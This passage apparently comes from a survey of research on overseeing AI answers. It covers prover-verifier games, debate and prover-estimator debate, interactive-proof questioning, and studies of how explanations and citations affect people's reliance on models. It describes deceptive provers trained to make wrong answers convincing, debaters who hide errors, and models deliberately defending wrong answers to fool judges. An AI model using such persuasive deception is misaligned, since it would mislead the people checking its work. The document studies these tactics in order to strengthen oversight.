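The verifier now has to resist only provers of the same kind as the helpful one. Neural networks can't be expected to meet even these conditions perfectly, so the researchers aimed for a helpful prover that was usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that withstood a limited set of attacks. To test the verifiers, they trained new deceptive provers against each one and counted the training steps before an attack succeeded. Later verifiers generally took more training steps to fool, but this doesn't establish a limit on how often a prover could succeed with enough training.

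The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover so similar to it could more easily predict its mistakes. Poorly chosen training settings might also explain both failures.

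### How well people judged the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover solely to give correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

They then recruited 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. Four people did no better than chance, so the researchers left out their results. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on solutions heavily optimised for correctness as on less optimised ones. For the helpful prover, the judges' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds, even though the training used only the known answers and the small verifier's scores, with no feedback from people on legibility. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's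 solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

The wrong solutions in this study were the provers' ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The evidence on deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution. Their accuracy was fairly high at first but fell in later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

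Later deceptions were harder to catch, perhaps because their errors were less obvious. An early solution answered a question about unsold lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons, so each of two flatmates would pay $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step is right, so a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

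Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one fairly easy set. It's unclear whether a model trained on school mathematics would write more legible arguments about a diagnosis.

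### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

A model may lose accuracy when it has to solve a problem and write for a weak reader at the same time. In February 2026, Kim and Lee gave these jobs to separate models. A solver trained only for correctness produces a solution, and a translator rewrites it so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A deceptive translator receives the solution and the correct answer, and tries to make a wrong answer convincing. The verifier trains on the output of both translators.

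They used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translators and a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less certain. Kim and Lee point out that their version of that game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score.

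The study also didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. The translator's text generally became shorter and more structured, but about 43% of the rewritten solutions were wrong. The study therefore shows that rewriting can preserve accuracy, but not that it helps readers spot wrong answers. The rewritten text can't have influenced the answers, because the solver had already chosen them.

### Adding an opponent

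A doctor who reads one argument may not notice what it leaves out. In a debate, a second model argues for the opposite answer. If an argument for heart disease omits that the patient is an endurance athlete, for instance, the opponent could point this out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and another reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different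 version from the one documented. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

Tests of debate have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which debates between people did not help judges who were short of time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite later experiments in which human and model judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single adviser told to defend the wrong answer half the time. The human judges made many of their errors with a single adviser because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

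### Errors that nobody can locate

An opponent who knows that an argument is wrong may still be unable to find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. For 8,051, the opponent soon finds the factor 83 and wins. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, no known method can find a factor in a reasonable time. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

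The opponent can only guess. If each range splits into ten smaller ones and this happens five times, its chance of reaching the false claim is one in 100,000. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A judge could also run the quick test, but many questions have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the problem also arose in earlier experiments on debate.

One earlier solution required the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For the computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of code works, and would lose the main advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

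### Estimating where the error might be

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the prover divides its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to find the error. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low. It then divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge a claim directly. In each round, the prover's reward depends on how far the estimator's earlier probability differs from the one its new probabilities imply, and on whether the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces the new probabilities.

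In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't find the false one either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. When that claim is divided into ten again, the estimate for each smaller claim is 99%, which is off by 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the error from both sides.

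The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions. The first is that some prover of the kind in training can correctly answer every smaller claim that its argument relies on. The second is stability, which means that small doubts about the parts must not cause large doubts about the whole. If every part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

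where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. At least two of those eight would have to be overturned before the drug lost its majority. A one-in-four doubt about each of the eight could be enough for this to happen every time, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the whole argument fail every time if no two errors ever occurred together.

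Debate is therefore a poor fit for mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An honest estimator can still win on average against a wrong but unstable argument. But honest provers will also lose if the only correct arguments they can find are unstable.

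The protocol is also limited in practice because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each step. Going from two claims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million, so each step can contain only a few claims. The results are averages over many questions, so they concern whether training rewards correct answers, and a judge may still be wrong about a particular patient. A correction in July 2026 fixed an error in the definition of stability. The paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

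### Choosing evidence about a patient

A debate can be much simpler if the debaters can only reveal facts. Sukovic and Radanovic tried this in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), using the records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each decision was a choice among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two programs argued for different treatments by taking turns revealing three facts each from the patient's record of 44. A judge saw only those six facts and decided which treatment they justified better.

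The judge was a small neural network, not a doctor. Sukovic and Radanovic trained it on pairs of treatments, one that the patient's clinician had chosen and one picked at random, and assumed that the clinician's choice was always right. These are the judge's results with different evidence, where guessing would give 50%:

| How the six facts were chosen | Judge agreed with the clinician |
|---|---|
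| At random | 65% |
| Highest Shapley values | About 70% |
| By a program arguing for the clinician's treatment | Nearly 90% |

Shapley values measure which facts influenced the program's choice of treatment, and those may not be the facts that best support that choice. The arguing programs also had an advantage because they had trained against this judge. The result shows that influential facts can make weak arguments, but it doesn't show that the Shapley values described the program's decisions badly.

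A second test added an opponent trained to make the judge prefer the other treatment. Sukovic and Radanovic had trained one of the arguing programs without an opponent. When it revealed three facts and the opponent followed with three of its own, the judge agreed with the clinician 38% of the time. With programs trained through debate, the judge still agreed with the clinician about 85% of the time. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have taught the programs to choose facts that were hard to rebut.

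Sukovic and Radanovic also used the debates to train the program that chose treatments. The program's reward combined the patient's progress with the judge's verdict. After this training, its treatments won the judge's approval far more often, with little loss in estimated patient outcomes. But the judge's approval measured agreement with past clinicians, so a better treatment that no clinician had tried would have lost the debate.

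### Questioning a single model

A doctor usually has one model and no opponent to challenge it, so she has to question it herself. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues analysed this kind of conversation as an interactive proof, with the model as prover and the person as verifier. Their analysis allows for mistakes by the verifier, because people get tired and misread things, whereas classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly.

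In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, she picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with fixed records. A failed check ends the review. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most $q$, and she performs each check correctly with probability at least $c$, then a false claim passes a round with probability at most

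$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$, and the judge accepts the claim when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$. The chance that she ever accepts a false claim is then at most $\delta$, whatever the model outputs.

If one of 100 requirements contains a conflict, checking a requirement at random misses it at least 99% of the time. If the judge is right in 90% of her checks, the chance that a check misses the conflict, $\bar q$, is 0.991, and she needs 332 passed checks in a row to keep the risk of false acceptance below 5%. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of a review that won't fit a budget of 20 rounds. Going through the whole list twice would take her only 200 checks, and she would miss the conflict just 1% of the time if her mistakes are independent.

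Longer reviews also make her more likely to reject a true claim, because a single misreading can lead her to reject a sound schedule. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least $a$ in each round, she accepts a true claim after $n$ rounds with probability at least $(ac)^n$. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on wrongful rejection sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, or above the number of checks she can manage, the theory can't guarantee that the review meets both limits.

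The person needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and she must set the acceptance rule in advance. She may follow up on anything suspicious, but some of her checks must still come from the random draw. The reliability $c$ must hold in every round, even if the model words accurate answers in ways that are hard to check, and a person's average success rate doesn't establish that it does.

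Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Suppose someone has to confirm the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Redoing the whole multiplication perfectly would expose any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume a 6.2% chance of a slip, which exceeds their 5% limit on false acceptance. Five quick randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, take the same total effort and reduce the chance of false acceptance to at most 3.3%. The comparison depends on those assumptions, and the full multiplication also meets the limit if it is easier than they assumed.

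Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether people can meet these conditions. They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, it fooled Haiku in 6% to 9% of runs. But on 513 harder questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. A judge that can't follow the subject may gain nothing from asking questions.

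To check a diagnosis this way, the doctor would need something like the organiser's complete list, with at least one item that fails whenever the diagnosis is wrong. Such lists are rare in medicine. She can still ask the model why it ruled out the effects of athletic training, and the reply may reveal a mistake, but nobody can tell her how likely that is.

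## How justifications affect the people who read them

Researchers can measure how often people accept a model's right and wrong answers with and without a justification. Most of the justifications tested made people accept more right answers, and many also made them accept more wrong ones. However, nobody can tell a doctor how likely she is to catch a particular mistake.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

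Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer because a model gave it, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A justification can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a group of doctors judges a model's diagnoses with and without an explanation:

| | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 80% | 40% |
| With explanation | 90% | 60% |

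A doctor judges correctly when she accepts a right diagnosis or rejects a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, and she accepts a share $a$ of its right diagnoses and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, her accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)(1-b).$$

Suppose an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 90% when the model is right, but lowers it from 60% to 40% when the model is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the explanation raises her overall accuracy from 78% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) to 85% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the model is right 60% of the time, the explanation lowers her overall accuracy from 72% to 70%. The explanation improves her overall accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

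Even the rise to 85% doesn't show that the explanation helped the doctors spot errors, since a doctor who accepted every diagnosis from the better model would be right 90% of the time. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong diagnoses shrank from 40 points to 30, so the doctors became worse at telling them apart. A justification that raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones improves accuracy however good the model is.

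### Early experiments on explanations

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI did better alone than with a person making the final decision. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations could have produced that improvement merely by persuading people to agree with the AI.

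Bansal and colleagues therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the admission test questions.

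On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference overall on beer reviews, book reviews or law school questions. On beer reviews and law school questions, they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. This didn't happen on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

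Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way through and draws the path, anyone can follow the line and check. If the path crosses a wall, though, the maze may still have a way through. Highlighted words in a film review may show what the AI relied on, but the reader still has to judge the whole review.

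Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, people working with the AI and its explanations did better than people alone or the AI alone, and all five used explanations that let people check the AI's answer. In three others, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, with or without explanations. In the remaining 21, they did not. The pattern fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

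They also warn against judging a single decision by hindsight. Someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it turns out to be wrong. The same caution applies to the experiments on language models, in which researchers often arrange for half the answers to be wrong. A participant who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time may be mistaken about the one in the experiment without being careless.

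### Explanations from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. The participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column averages the participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

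| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, as in most of the earlier experiments, but they raised acceptance of right answers by more. People's accuracy therefore went up slightly, though it stayed below 50%.

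Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a source gives people something to check. But if the model were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would raise people's accuracy from 69% to 74%.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. An explanation can therefore help an attentive reader notice an error, but most people here missed the contradiction or accepted the answer anyway.

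### Sources that few readers open

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, the participants' accuracy was:

| | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| Sources shown and at least one opened | 37.0% |
| Sources shown but none opened | 24.2% |
| No sources shown | 19.5% |

People who opened a source did best, but they still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. They chose to look, so they may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. Showing sources had an overall benefit of about 8 percentage points when the model was wrong. This effect is better established because Kim and colleagues controlled which answers came with sources.

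People check even less in ordinary searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page had an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages and 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers reconstructed the search pages in April, so some people may have seen a different version, but it is unlikely that these differences concealed a high rate of checking.

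People asked to judge the accuracy of an answer don't always check its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems. Click rates on references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. By contrast, participants in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues opened sources 64% of the time while thinking aloud in front of a researcher.

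Citations can make people trust an answer more even if they don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the links came at random from other people's questions. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones did, so some people probably noticed the mismatch. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

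In a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that references raised trust in search answers by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the page, so they encouraged some checking. Neither experiment measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. But a citation can help a reader who never opens it judge an answer only if right answers have citations more often than wrong ones, which isn't the case when a system cites sources for everything.

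### Doctors who read the citations

Getting people to read the sources may not be enough. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The doctor had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

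The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions, since no comparison group did that without CORA. The doctors did no better than CORA would have done alone.

The next table covers the cases in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both.

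| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor was right: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. This complicates Fok and Weld's theory, because these doctors did check. Checking a path through a maze gives a conclusive result, but doctors can misjudge whether a paragraph from a dermatology textbook supports an answer.

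The 35% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't control which citations seemed supportive. A doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to think the citations supported CORA's answer and to switch to it. To find out whether the citations caused the switch, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong answer with different citations and with none.

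*AI Consilium* (2026) describes other experiments with doctors that give reason for caution. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

### Warnings about uncertainty

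If justifications make people too trusting, developers could have the model express doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlighting marked parts of an answer as more or less certain. The highlighting lowered trust overall, even when it marked some passages as highly certain and others as doubtful.

Lower trust can reduce accuracy. Suppose a warning makes the doctors from the first example accept 70% of right diagnoses instead of 80%, and 30% of wrong ones instead of 40%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 78% to 70%. A warning that reduces both rates by the same amount raises accuracy only if the model is wrong more than half the time. The warning may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong diagnosis does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

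Expressions of doubt are useful only if they are stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, and experiments have had mixed results on how well people use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, and it didn't reliably make them better at deciding when to rely on the model. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showing a confidence figure alone was as useful as showing it with an explanation. The researchers had first recalibrated the AI that classified reviews so that its confidence reflected its error rate more closely. A chatbot's statement that it is "fairly sure" may be less dependable.

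### Defending an answer or questioning it

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that the usual aim of explanations is wrong, and that the field needs more explanations that help people question a model, find its faults and learn from what it does well. They want more results like the one found using LIME, that a classifier relied on the word "Posting". They have developers and auditors in mind more than patients or bank customers. They also disagree that every new method needs a user study, because the reactions of medical students, for example, may be a poor guide to a method designed for expert radiologists.

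*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. For a diagnosis, the model could present the evidence for and against each possibility and leave the decision to the doctor. This is close to what Biecek and Samek want, since the doctor could also use the evidence to question the model. The paper adds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

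Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared explanations that defend an answer with explanations that argue both sides. They divided 125 people who had finished high school into five equal groups and gave each person eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

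| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, which favours explanations that invite questions. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference from showing nothing was about seven judgments and could easily be chance. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. If the model were right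 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would make people's judgments 72% accurate with traces and 66% accurate with arguments on both sides.

Bansal and colleagues had tried showing evidence for two competing answers, with many more participants, and found no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. The case for two-sided explanations therefore rests on a small study and a plausible idea. It may also matter that Palod's participants couldn't solve most of the problems themselves, while Bansal's could read a beer review and judge it for themselves.

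Whether a justification helps people act depends on how researchers measure it. When Theta gave a wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. The explanation would count as helpful if researchers measured only how ready people felt to act, even though it made them accept more errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly calls for measuring objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

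Palod's experiment also bears on whether a useful explanation has to be faithful. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered and had no access to how R1 had reached its answers. Participants still judged those answers slightly more accurately with the arguments than without them. They also rated the arguments helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own traces. Fok and Weld had argued that for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than its faithfulness. But a developer who used V3's arguments to look for faults in R1 could easily be misled.

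None of these experiments tests Biecek and Samek's main claim, because the participants judged one answer at a time and had no chance to repair the model. A direct test would give developers a model with a known fault, such as relying on the brand of the recording machine, and count how many found the fault with each kind of explanation.
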